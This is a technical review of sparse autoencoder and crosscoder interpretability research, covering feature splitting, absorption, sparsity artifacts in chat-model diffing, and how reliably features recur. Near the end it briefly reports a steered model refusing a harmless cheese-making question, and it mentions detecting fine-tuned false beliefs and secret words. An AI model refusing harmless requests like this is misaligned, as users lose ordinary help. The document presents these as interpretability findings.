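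Whether a larger dictionary adds a concept depends heavily on how often the text mentions it. Templeton and colleagues tested this with chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that a dictionary became more likely than not to include a concept at a frequency slightly below one over the number of live latents (those that ever fire). The largest dictionary had about 12 million live latents, so its cut-off was somewhat below one mention per 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents. Even the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list all of them, so a missing latent is poor evidence that the network lacks the concept.

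Splitting can also move latents from one category to another. Many latents in Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionary fire on a single token wherever it occurs, such as a "P" that begins a longer word. Any of the usual schemes would count these as token-level. The larger dictionaries have many contextual latents for "P", which fire in different contexts and have different effects on the model's predictions. Bricken and colleagues suspected that the token-level version was a product of the small dictionary. A model can learn what usually follows "P" without using the layer they studied, so it would gain little from using that layer's capacity for a pure "P" detector.

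Anthropic's "Towards Monosemanticity" conjectured that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of features, which smaller dictionaries summarise. If so, splitting is harmless, because a small dictionary describes the same features in less detail. In a later update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the same group was more cautious. They kept finding interpretable features but no clear evidence that these were the "true features".

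### Stitching a large dictionary into a small one

If the map comparison is right and larger dictionaries only add detail, each latent in a larger dictionary should either refine a latent in the smaller one or stand for something the smaller one missed. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) developed two methods to test this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They use "canonical units" to mean a set of features that is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no feature breaks down into simpler ones.

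They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, and doubled the dictionary each time from 768 latents to 98,304. An SAE's reconstruction is a sum of separate contributions, so a researcher can move latents from one dictionary to another without retraining either. Leask and colleagues call this stitching. It works as follows:

1. Add one latent from the larger SAE to the smaller SAE and measure the reconstruction error again.
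2. If the error falls, the latent supplies information that the smaller SAE lacked, and Leask and colleagues call it novel. If the error rises, the stitched SAE now counts the same information twice, and they call the latent a reconstruction latent.
3. Testing every combination would take too long, so use a shortcut. Treat a latent as novel if its decoder direction has a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the smaller SAE.
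4. Add all the novel latents. Then swap the rest in groups, taking out latents of the smaller SAE and putting in the similar ones from the larger.

At the end of this process, the smaller SAE has turned into the larger one. Of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE, 657 (43%) were novel compared with the 768-latent SAE. Adding them to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%. The larger SAE's error is about 18% lower than the smaller one's, so the novel latents account for roughly half of the improvement.

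One of the 657 fires on the phrase "make sure". The closest latents in the smaller SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3 to it. On text where this latent is active, the smaller SAE's error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rises only from 2.23 to 2.52. The smaller SAE therefore loses some of the information about "make sure", rather than just representing it more vaguely.

Swapping the other latents, by contrast, almost always reduces the number of active latents, because the larger SAE describes the same information more sparsely. Leask and colleagues say in one place that the error falls on average and in another that it generally rises. Either way, a larger dictionary uses much of its extra capacity to describe, with fewer active latents, information that the smaller one already captured.

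Retraining alone is unlikely to explain the 43%. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents had a close match, although Paulo and Belrose found only partial overlap between seeds. The choice of cosine threshold matters more. For two SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, Leask and colleagues found that the boundary between helpful and redundant latents was near 0.4, so the usual threshold of 0.7 would have labeled many redundant latents as novel. A threshold that sorts latents well in one model can therefore give the wrong count in another.

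### Latents that break down into other latents

Some latents in the larger dictionaries resemble several latents in a smaller one. They look more like the "red triangle" latent, which combines a colour and a shape, than like products of simple splitting, in which each new latent has one predecessor.

Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of the GPT-2 SAEs, instead of on the model's activations. This meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities.

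To test these breakdowns, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick out the latent from five candidates. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, where guessing would give 20%. The meta-latents also resemble the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest direction from such an SAE, the meta-SAE's reconstruction got only slightly worse.

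This is good evidence that many latents in large dictionaries are not atomic, but it does not show that meta-latents are atomic. A meta-SAE also has a dictionary size and a sparsity rule, and different choices might break the Einstein latent down differently. The breakdown is also incomplete, since the meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions it was meant to reconstruct.

The Einstein latent is also hard to categorize, because one of its components concerns spelling while others concern science and fame. A judge who reads the top passages has to put the latent in one category, even though the components of its direction belong in different ones.

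### Absorption

The capital E in the breakdown of Einstein is an example of a more general problem that Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. They studied first letters because everyone agrees which words start with S, so they could check whether a latent fires when it should.

Gemma 2 2B can name a word's first letter when a prompt gives it a few examples. Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe for each letter, a simple classifier that predicts the letter from the model's activations. They then looked for latents that detect the same letters. In a dictionary of about 16,000 latents, one seems to mean "starts with S". It fires on most words that begin with S but not on "short", where a different latent for "short" and its variants fires instead.

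To find where the information about the letter had gone, the researchers switched off the "short" latent. The model became much less inclined to answer S, and switching off any other latent didn't have nearly as large an effect. When they repeated the experiment after removing the part of the "short" latent's direction that lay along the probe's, the effect disappeared. The latent had therefore also been encoding that the word starts with S. Its direction is only about a fifth as well aligned with the probe as the main latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so the two contribute similar amounts.

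The sparsity penalty explains why training produces this arrangement. Let a be the direction for "starts with S" and b the direction for whatever else distinguishes "short", and suppose that both have length 1 and are at right angles. The activation for "short" is then a + b. An SAE can rebuild it in two ways:

- With separate latents for a and b, each has strength 1. Two latents are active and the L1 penalty is 1 + 1 = 2.
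- With a merged latent whose direction is (a + b)/√2, which also has length 1, the strength must be √2. One latent is active and the L1 penalty is √2, about 1.41.

Both reconstructions are perfect, but merging has a lower penalty, so training favors it. Chanin and colleagues' proof leaves the merged direction at its full length of √2, so the penalty falls from 2 to 1. If the penalty instead multiplies each latent's strength by the length of its direction, as Templeton and colleagues' does, it falls to √2. TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, but merging still frees one of the K places for another latent, and Chanin and colleagues found absorption in TopK SAEs too.

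The merger explains why the general "starts with S" latent does not fire on "short". If the merged latent already supplies all of a + b, the general latent has to stay off, or the reconstruction would contain a twice. An encoder direction of a − b achieves this. Its dot product with a is 1, so the latent fires on other S words, and its dot product with a + b is 1 − 1 = 0, so the latent does not fire on "short".

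Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism in a toy model with four features at right angles. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. The researchers then made feature 1 (present 5% of the time) occur only with feature 0 (present 25% of the time), changing nothing else, and the latent for feature 0 stopped firing when feature 1 was present. At these frequencies, the average sparsity penalty for the pair is 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30 with separate latents and 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × √2, about 0.27, with absorption.

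Dictionaries are usually matched by their latents' decoder directions, which can miss absorption. In the toy model, the general latent's decoder direction is still exactly a, so this method would match it to the latent that a smaller SAE had found. Its encoder direction, a − b, has a cosine of 1/√2, or 0.71, with a, just above the 0.7 threshold. If the latent also has an exception for another word, with a direction c at right angles to both a and b, its encoder direction becomes a − b − c and the cosine drops to 0.58. The latent therefore recurs by both measures when it has one exception, but only by the decoder measure when it has two.

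Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. They consider their figures conservative because their measure excludes cases where the main latent fires weakly or where several latents share the absorbed direction.

In the "P" example, a larger dictionary replaced a token-level latent with contextual ones, but here it adds token-level latents. Single words such as "short" get their own latents, and a more general latent stops activating on them. Dictionary size can therefore raise or lower the share of token-level latents, so a percentage from one dictionary does not measure the network itself.

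### Genera and species, or an arbitrary cut

One could read all this as evidence for a natural classification. A biological genus can contain several species, as the cat genus does, and "San Francisco" could be related to its eleven successors in the same way. The toy model offers some support, since the hole appeared only after the experimenters made one feature depend on another, so it is a response to structure in the data. Chanin and colleagues suggest using absorption to detect hierarchies. It would be an imperfect detector, because they also saw a weaker form of absorption when the narrower feature occurred without the broader one 5% of the time.

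There is also some evidence that language models store certain concepts hierarchically. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds on work by Kiho Park and others on the geometry of such concepts. In that account, the direction for "corgi" is the sum of a direction for "dog" and another that distinguishes corgis from other dogs. The directions that distinguish breeds lie together in a small subspace. If this is right, the network contains both "dog" and "corgi", and neither a coarse dictionary nor a fine one is wrong.

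Hierarchies can also appear within one dictionary. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on a text-embedding model's outputs for about 425,000 abstracts of astronomy and machine learning papers. They found "feature families", in which a common parent latent occurs together with several rarer children. In the astronomy dictionaries, children typically occurred with their parent 7 to 12 times as often as with each other. In the machine learning dictionaries, the ratio was only 1.2 to 3.5. Depending on the dictionary, between 23% and 41% of latents belonged to a family that met the researchers' standard for clarity. The method links latents into trees by construction, so the ratios are better evidence of hierarchy than the trees themselves. The SAEs were trained on a text-embedding model's outputs, so the results are weak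 evidence of how a language model organises its internal activations.

The analogy with biology is limited because each species belongs to exactly one genus, while latents do not form a tree. Bricken and colleagues found that latents at one dictionary size both split and merge to form those at the next, and Leask and colleagues' composite latents have several predecessors. "Einstein", for example, belongs under scientists, under Germany and under words that start with E. These groupings cut across each other, as florists' and botanists' classifications do in Dupré's work, and each may correspond to something the network uses.

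Even where concepts are nested, dictionary size determines how finely an SAE divides them. The frequency rule suggests that a larger dictionary or different text would have changed the number of San Francisco latents from eleven, and nothing about the network makes eleven the correct number. In this respect, the level of detail is like the rank of species among microbes.

### Dictionaries that keep several levels

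If the training objective creates the holes, a different objective might prevent them. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several dictionaries inside one another, like Russian dolls. Their largest SAE has 65,536 latents. The first 2,048 have to rebuild each activation as well as they can without help, and so do the first 6,144, the first 14,336 and the first 30,720. The loss adds up the errors at all five sizes:

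Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. This removes the incentive for absorption. If "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 latents and "short" is not, a hole at "short" makes the smallest reconstruction worse, and the later latent cannot repair it.

Bussmann and colleagues studied a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, they found one that fires on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fires on "Lily" or "Sue", which now have latents of their own. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also has separate latents for both names, but its latent for female names still fires on them.

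The researchers then compared the design with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active latents per token in each:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Bussmann and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs stayed level or improved on almost all measures as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while other designs often got worse. They conclude that the problems of large SAEs are "artifacts of myopic training objectives" and not fundamental limits. Their results support this for absorption. The first-letter categories had gaps because of how researchers trained the SAE, even though the activations contained the information.

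*Feature Hedging* (2025), however, identifies a drawback of this design. The innermost dictionary is in effect a narrow SAE, and a narrow SAE without enough latents for the children tends to mix some of their directions into the parent. This is the reverse of absorption, which subtracts the child from the parent's encoder, as in a − b. In a toy model with one parent and three children, the two errors can nearly cancel if the levels are weighted correctly. But the experimenter knew the toy model's true features and could see when the balance was right, which is not possible for most features in a language model.

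The nested sizes are also a choice. Whether a concept counts as general or specific depends partly on whether its latent is among the first 2,048, and that cutoff has no theoretical basis.

Muchane and colleagues build the hierarchy into the SAE. Each top-level latent has a small SAE attached, whose latents are its children. The small SAE runs only when the parent is active, and only one child can be active at a time. A top-level latent for marriage, which also fires on the Hindi word "shaadi", has children for divorce and engagement. This design reconstructed Gemma 2 2B's activations better than a standard TopK SAE did. That is only modest evidence for a hierarchy in the network, because the attached SAEs also add capacity. Every parent gets the same number of children, 16 in some versions and 64 in others, much as William Macleay sorted animals into circles of five. The number of children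 is therefore not evidence about the concept.

A hierarchy that a researcher identifies after training also needs a test. The usual criterion is coverage, which requires that the parent be active nearly every time the child is. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) show in *Tree SAE* that this criterion accepts false parent-child pairs. One of their latents fires mainly on words about time, such as "today" and "morning". Coverage counts a latent for political words, such as "Republican" and "Democrat", as one of its children because the time latent is also weakly active on those words. A latent that fires on 20% of all tokens passes as the parent of many others, although it has no clear meaning.

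Cao and colleagues therefore add a condition about directions. They train a probe to recognise when the child is active and require the decoder directions of both parent and child to align with it:

score = min(d* · d_child, d* · d_parent)

Here d* is the probe's direction. Two latents for narrower time expressions pass as children of the time latent, but the political latent fails. A test on GPT-2 Small counted a pair as hierarchical if both its directions were among the five dictionary directions that best matched the probe. The paper's own design, which assigns children to parents during training, produced substantially more hierarchical pairs than Matryoshka, TopK or matching-pursuit SAEs.

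The comparison somewhat favours Tree SAEs, because their training loss pushes parent and child to satisfy the condition the test measures. Even so, some of their assigned pairs fail the test. The number of children a parent has also depends on the training procedure, which assigns more children to parents that are often active or leave large errors.

Some other designs that aim at hierarchy still have the older problems. Matching-pursuit SAEs, introduced in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), choose latents one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left unexplained. Cao and colleagues found that these gave the best reconstructions of the four designs but did worse than plain TopK on both absorption and splitting. A nested dictionary also still has to pass the recurrence test. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting keeps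 the early latents general but does not guarantee that the same ones come back in another training run or at another sparsity level.

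## A category created by the sparsity penalty: features found only in the chat model

Dictionary size affects how finely an SAE divides a topic, and the sparsity rule can determine which class a latent falls into. The clearest example of the latter comes from research on chat training. Developers train a base model to continue ordinary text, then train it on conversations so that it follows instructions and refuses some requests. An early method for comparing the two versions found many latents that seemed to exist only in the chat model. Later work traced most of those it examined to the L1 sparsity penalty.

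### One dictionary for two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, a kind of SAE that reads activations from several places at once. To compare two models, researchers run the same text through both and train one dictionary on the paired activations. Each latent has a single strength fᵢ on a token but two decoder directions, dᵢ for the base model and dᵢ′ for the chat model. If x and x′ are the two activations, training minimises the average of

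‖x − x̂‖² + ‖x′ − x̂′‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖dᵢ‖ + ‖dᵢ′‖)

If only the chat model uses a feature, giving it a direction in the base model adds to the penalty without improving the reconstruction, so training should shrink that direction to zero. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, then compared the lengths of each latent's two directions. The latents fell into three distinct groups: shared, base-only and chat-only. The base-only and chat-only groups each had between four and five thousand latents, most of which were not immediately interpretable.

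In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that exclusive latents fire about ten times as often as shared ones, many of them in unrelated contexts. They suspected that this happens because latents compete for space in the dictionary. The penalty applies twice to a shared latent, but that latent also reduces the error in two models, so its net benefit is twice that of a comparable exclusive latent. An exclusive latent therefore has to cover more material to get a place in the dictionary. In synthetic data with 700 true features, a dictionary of 1,024 latents reproduced the pattern. With 450 true features and 4,096 latents, the two groups fired about equally often.

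### How a shared feature can look exclusive

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, repeated the comparison on Gemma 2 2B with a crosscoder of 73,728 latents. They sorted the latents by relative length:

Δ = ½ (1 + (‖dᵢ′‖ − ‖dᵢ‖) / max(‖dᵢ′‖, ‖dᵢ‖))

A latent is chat-only if Δ is at least 0.9, meaning its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction. It is base-only if Δ is at most 0.1 and shared if Δ is between 0.4 and 0.6. The crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents, 1,437 base-only latents and 53,569 shared ones.

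Minder and colleagues then identified two ways an L1 penalty can remove a latent's base direction even though the base model has the feature.

They call one of these complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature adds 10 units to the chat model's activation and 4 units to the base model's, along the same direction, and a single latent represents it. Let u be the latent's contribution to the chat reconstruction and v its contribution to the base reconstruction. If λ is 8, this latent's part of the loss is

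(10 − u)² + (4 − v)² + 8(u + v)

The chat terms are lowest at u = 6. The base terms come out as follows:

| v | Error, (4 − v)² | Penalty, 8v | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 1 | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| 4 | 0 | 32 | 32 |

The best value is v = 0. The penalty in effect subtracts 4 units from each model's contribution, leaving 6 for the chat model and none for the base model. The latent therefore has a Δ of 1, although the true base-to-chat ratio of 4 to 10 would give 0.8, outside the chat-only class.

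This result depends on how the penalty combines the two lengths. Lindsey and colleagues add them. The alternative is to treat both directions as a single vector and penalize its length, √(‖dᵢ‖² + ‖dᵢ′‖²). In the example, that penalty would shorten both contributions in the same proportion, and Δ would stay at 0.8. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that crosscoders with the combined length produce no exclusive latents.

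The other problem, latent decoupling, occurs when a chat-only latent and a base-only latent together represent a feature that both models share. Suppose both models contain a feature at strength 1 along the same direction. A shared latent with two directions of length 1 has a sparsity penalty of λ(1 + 1) = 2λ. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent that fire together have the same total penalty, λ + λ, and reconstruct the activations equally well. The L1 loss therefore does not favor the shared latent.

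Decoupling can even reduce the number of latents needed when the models use a feature in overlapping but different contexts. An accurate description would need three latents, one for the shared contexts and one for each model's own contexts. The L1 crosscoder can achieve the same loss with two, one per model. The chat model's latent then looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model uses the feature in many of the same contexts.

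Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60% of these pairs fired mainly in different contexts, which suggests that the models represent some concepts in the same way but use them on different text. In such cases, the chat model has a new feature only if we define a feature by when the model uses it as well as by its direction.

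A BatchTopK rule removes both incentives. It does not penalize length, so the best values in the shrinkage example are u = 10 and v = 4, and Δ is 0.8. It limits the number of active latents instead, so a decoupled pair takes up two slots where a shared latent would take up one.

### How many chat-only latents survived

To check individual latents, Minder and colleagues developed a diagnostic called Latent Scaling:

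1. Take a latent's chat direction and its strength on each token, and find the multiplier that best fits this pattern to the base model's activations.
2. Find the best multiplier for the chat model's activations too, and divide the base multiplier by it. A ratio near 0 means that the base model lacks the feature, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally.
3. Repeat the calculation separately for what the crosscoder reconstructs and for what it leaves unexplained. After shrinkage, the feature turns up in the base model's unexplained part. After decoupling, it turns up in the base model's reconstruction, because another latent supplies it.

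In the shrinkage example, the latent has 10 units to explain in the chat model, and 4 units are left unexplained in the base model, so the error ratio is 0.4. A decoupled pair that always fires together has a reconstruction ratio of 1. Minder and colleagues accept a latent as chat-specific only if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5, so neither example qualifies.

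They also ran the diagnostic on other pairs of models, including a chat model with further training on medicine and a reasoning model with further reinforcement learning. They counted a latent as false if its ratio was above 0.6:

| Fine-tuned model | Exclusive latents, L1 | False | Exclusive latents, BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
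| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

The two Gemma chat crosscoders had the same dictionary size and nearly the same L0, about 100, so the sparsity rule is the most likely reason for the difference between 3,176 and 134.

The figure of 134 depends on the cut-off for Δ, so it is not a count of the features that chat training added to Gemma. When Minder and colleagues counted latents by Latent Scaling instead, the BatchTopK crosscoder had 301 with both ratios below 0.2, 979 below 0.4 and 2,035 below 0.6. The L1 crosscoder had 13, 201 and 982. The BatchTopK crosscoder has more chat-specific latents at each cut-off, but the counts do not level off at any point that could mark the edge of the class.

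BatchTopK has its own bias, which favours shared latents. It will choose a latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2, over one that reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. When Minder and colleagues chose the active latents separately for each model, they found more chat-only latents, but more of them were decoupled, and the number that passed the diagnostic did not increase.

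### The geometry each rule assumes

Changing the sparsity rule replaces one set of assumptions with another. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) identify some of these assumptions in *Projecting Assumptions* by asking which activations can switch a latent on.

A ReLU latent is active when eᵢ · x + bᵢ is above zero. The inputs that meet this condition lie on one side of a flat boundary, in a region Hindupur and colleagues call a half-space. JumpReLU moves the boundary but keeps it flat. Either kind of latent can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. A TopK latent's activation also depends on the competing latents. It is active in a region made up of high-dimensional pyramids, which suits concepts that lie at different angles. TopK also allows K latents for every token, as if every concept needed the same number of dimensions.

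Suppose the activations for concepts A and B lie in the same direction from the origin, A's at 1 unit and B's at 3. A flat cut at 2 units isolates B. The other side of the cut contains A, but also the origin and everything beyond it, so a ReLU latent can isolate A only if no other concept lies there. A rule based on angle has trouble isolating either concept because A and B lie at the same angle.

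Hindupur and colleagues tested this on two-dimensional data with clusters at different distances from the origin. They used an F1 score to measure how well the best latents picked out a cluster. The score is 1 if a latent fires on all of the cluster's points and nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU scored 1 on an outer cluster but at most 0.5 on an inner one that no flat cut could separate. TopK had middling scores on both.

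In another experiment, five clusters each filled between 6 and 126 dimensions of a 128-dimensional space. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when K exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions, whereas ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents for the larger clusters. SpaDE, Hindupur and colleagues' own design, compares an activation's distances from learned landmarks. Its best latents scored 1 on both the inner and the outer cluster. SpaDE is also built on the assumption that concepts are separated by distance, and Hindupur and colleagues do not recommend it for every purpose.

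The choice of rule seems to matter less on ordinary sentences. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with a known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained ReLU, TopK and SpaDE SAEs on two language models' activations. With every rule, most latents tracked only one of these properties, but each property was spread over many latents. A probe kept improving noticeably until it used at least ten latents. However, the test covered only four labelled properties, so it could not reveal concepts that the researchers did not label.

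### Too few or too many active latents

The number of active latents (L0) matters, as does the rule that limits it. Researchers have usually treated L0 as a trade-off, in which fewer active latents are easier to read but reconstruct the model's activations less accurately. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that L0 has a correct value and that an SAE with the wrong L0 learns the wrong features.

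A small example shows why allowing too few active latents per token can favor an incorrect dictionary. Let a and b be orthogonal features of length 1, with only one latent active per token. A correct dictionary, with one latent for each feature, makes no error on tokens with a single feature but misses one of the two when both are present, for a squared error of 1. Replacing the latent for b with a mixture, (a + b)/√2, lowers the error to 0 when both features are present but raises it to ½ when b occurs alone. The incorrect dictionary therefore has lower average error if tokens with both features are more than half as common as tokens with b alone.

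Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same effect in a synthetic model with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all of them. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture, yet the SAE had a lower reconstruction error than the correct dictionary at the same L0 (a mean squared error of 2.73 versus 4.88). Latents also combined features that rarely occurred together, giving them opposite signs. An L0 of 18 produced mixtures too, but many latents were still correct. Lowering L0 to the right value late in training corrected an SAE that had started too high, but raising it did not fully correct one that had started too low.

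Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use an indirect measure, the average similarity between an SAE's decoder directions. Mixed latents share components, which raises this similarity. In SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and simple classifiers built on a few latents also worked best at about that value. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The measure is more useful for ruling out values that are clearly too low than for finding an exact optimum, because some of the curves are nearly flat over a wide range.

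Minder and colleagues' Gemma crosscoders had an L0 of about 100. A crosscoder for two models may need a different L0 from an SAE for one, but the surviving chat-only latents could still be mixtures of correlated features. Minder and colleagues say they do not know how a different sparsity would affect their results.

With an L1 penalty, the researcher sets λ and not L0 itself. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, varied λ while training SAEs on synthetic data with 256 known features in 64 dimensions. The table gives averages over 20 fits for each value, all with 256 latents and the same data:

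| λ | Median cosine between a true feature and its closest latent | True features with a cosine of at least 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.47 | 2.2 |
| 0.0003 | 0.51 | 9.6 |
| 0.001 | 0.57 | 15.4 |
| 0.003 | 0.73 | 23.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.0 |

Recovery of the true features improved as the penalty grew, then collapsed. Even at the best setting, about 115 latents were active on an average input that contained about six true features. None of Plascencia's 200 fits, which also covered other settings, recovered the full set of features, although reconstruction was nearly perfect in all of them. This problem was harder than Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's, whose features were all at right angles to each other, and Plascencia used a plain L1 SAE without later refinements. The result still shows that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a correct dictionary.

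### The chat-only class and the five tests

The original chat-only class easily passes the recurrence test. Connor Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, trained a crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B and found the same three groups, with about 225 chat-only latents and 60 base-only ones out of 16,384. But they used the same kind of penalty as Lindsey and colleagues, and Minder and colleagues found signs of shrinkage and decoupling in this crosscoder too.

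The class does badly on the control test. The control would be a crosscoder trained on two copies of the same model, where every exclusive latent would be false. The arithmetic of decoupling implies that an L1 penalty would not prevent such latents. Among the real comparisons, the one with the reasoning model is closest to this control, because further training had changed that model relatively little. Under L1, 58 of its 59 exclusive latents were false.

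BatchTopK found no exclusive latents in that model, but it may have missed some. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Delta-Crosscoder* that standard crosscoders miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning because features common to both models use up the limited number of latents that can be active at once. Their version reserves 80% of the dictionary for non-shared latents and adds a loss term for the difference between the two models' activations. In ten models with known changes, such as a false belief or a secret word, it found latents that altered the corresponding behaviour.

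Methods agree poorly on how many features belong to this category, but better on some of the individual features. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) reserves part of the dictionary for each model, so the researcher chooses the number of exclusive latents in advance. On synthetic data with 102 truly exclusive features, this design recovered more of them than a standard BatchTopK crosscoder but usually produced more false positives. When used to compare Meta's Llama with Alibaba's Qwen, both designs found a latent in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. The reserved design also found several narrower latents for pro-China narratives, and one for American exceptionalism in Llama.

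The category is projectible only if a high Δ predicts something about the chat model's behaviour. Minder and colleagues tested this by adding groups of latents to the base model's activations, running the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measuring how far the resulting predictions still were from the chat model's own. They used all 3,176 chat-only latents from the L1 crosscoder and the 3,176 latents with the highest Δ from the BatchTopK crosscoder. Near the start of a response, the half of the BatchTopK latents with the higher Δ closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. Under L1, the half with the higher Δ did no better than the rest. When the researchers ranked the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead, the top half nearly matched the BatchTopK half with the higher Δ. The L1 crosscoder had therefore learned many useful chat latents, but the category "chat-only"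 did not separate them from the others.

The smaller BatchTopK class includes latents that fire on false statements by the user, questions about the model's own experiences and requests for harmful instructions. When Minder and colleagues activated the harmful-request latent on the prompt "How do I make cheese?", the model at first refused and cited safety precautions. Some evidence also suggests that the latents share a mechanism. About 40% of the class fires mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Copying the chat model's activations at only these markers brought the predictions at least as close to the chat model's as adding the more chat-specific half of the latents did.

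Even for this class, it is unclear whether chat training created the features or changed when the model uses them, and Minder and colleagues say that a crosscoder cannot distinguish these possibilities. Kassem and colleagues include a test that could help, in which they also add the latent's direction to the base model's activations. If the base model then shows the new behaviour, it already had that capacity, and fine-tuning made the capacity easier to activate.

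## Which features return when training is repeated

The chat-only class returned in separately trained crosscoders, but those crosscoders shared the L1 penalty that had produced most of its members. Researchers can also test whether individual latents recur. They keep the network, training text, dictionary size and sparsity rule fixed, change the random seed that sets an SAE's starting weights, and check which latents return. Each run may learn different latents because an SAE's loss has many local minima, which are dictionaries that no small adjustment would improve.

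### How many latents come back

Early evidence suggested that most latents would return when training was repeated. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) found that ordinary L1 SAEs trained on GPT-2 with two different random seeds learned similar latents.

Paulo and Belrose found much less agreement in January 2025, mainly with TopK SAEs. They trained two dictionaries of about 32,000 latents on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order. Judged by both encoder and decoder directions, the two dictionaries shared only 42% of their latents. Dictionaries of about 131,000 latents trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

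They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. About 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no partner in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of having a partner in each new run, only about 1% (0.58⁸) would be missing from all eight. Latents must therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to return.

Many of these orphans are easy to interpret. One responds to definite articles and other common words in legal and formal text, and its label has a detection score of 0.91. The closest latent in the second dictionary has a cosine similarity of only 0.27 to it and responds to punctuation and short joining words. Latents that appear in more dictionaries have better labels on average, but a good label is weak evidence that a latent will return.

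Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each latent returns. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active on a token. They picked one SAE as the anchor and, for each of its latents i, counted how many of the other 95 contained a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with it. If that count is Xᵢ, the estimated reappearance probability is

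p̂ᵢ = Xᵢ / 95

Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it has a match in at least 95% of the other SAEs (91 or more) and unstable if it has a match in at most 5% (four or fewer). On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable. These shares are approximate, since a comparison across models in the same paper gives 45% and 8% for the same layer and dictionary size.

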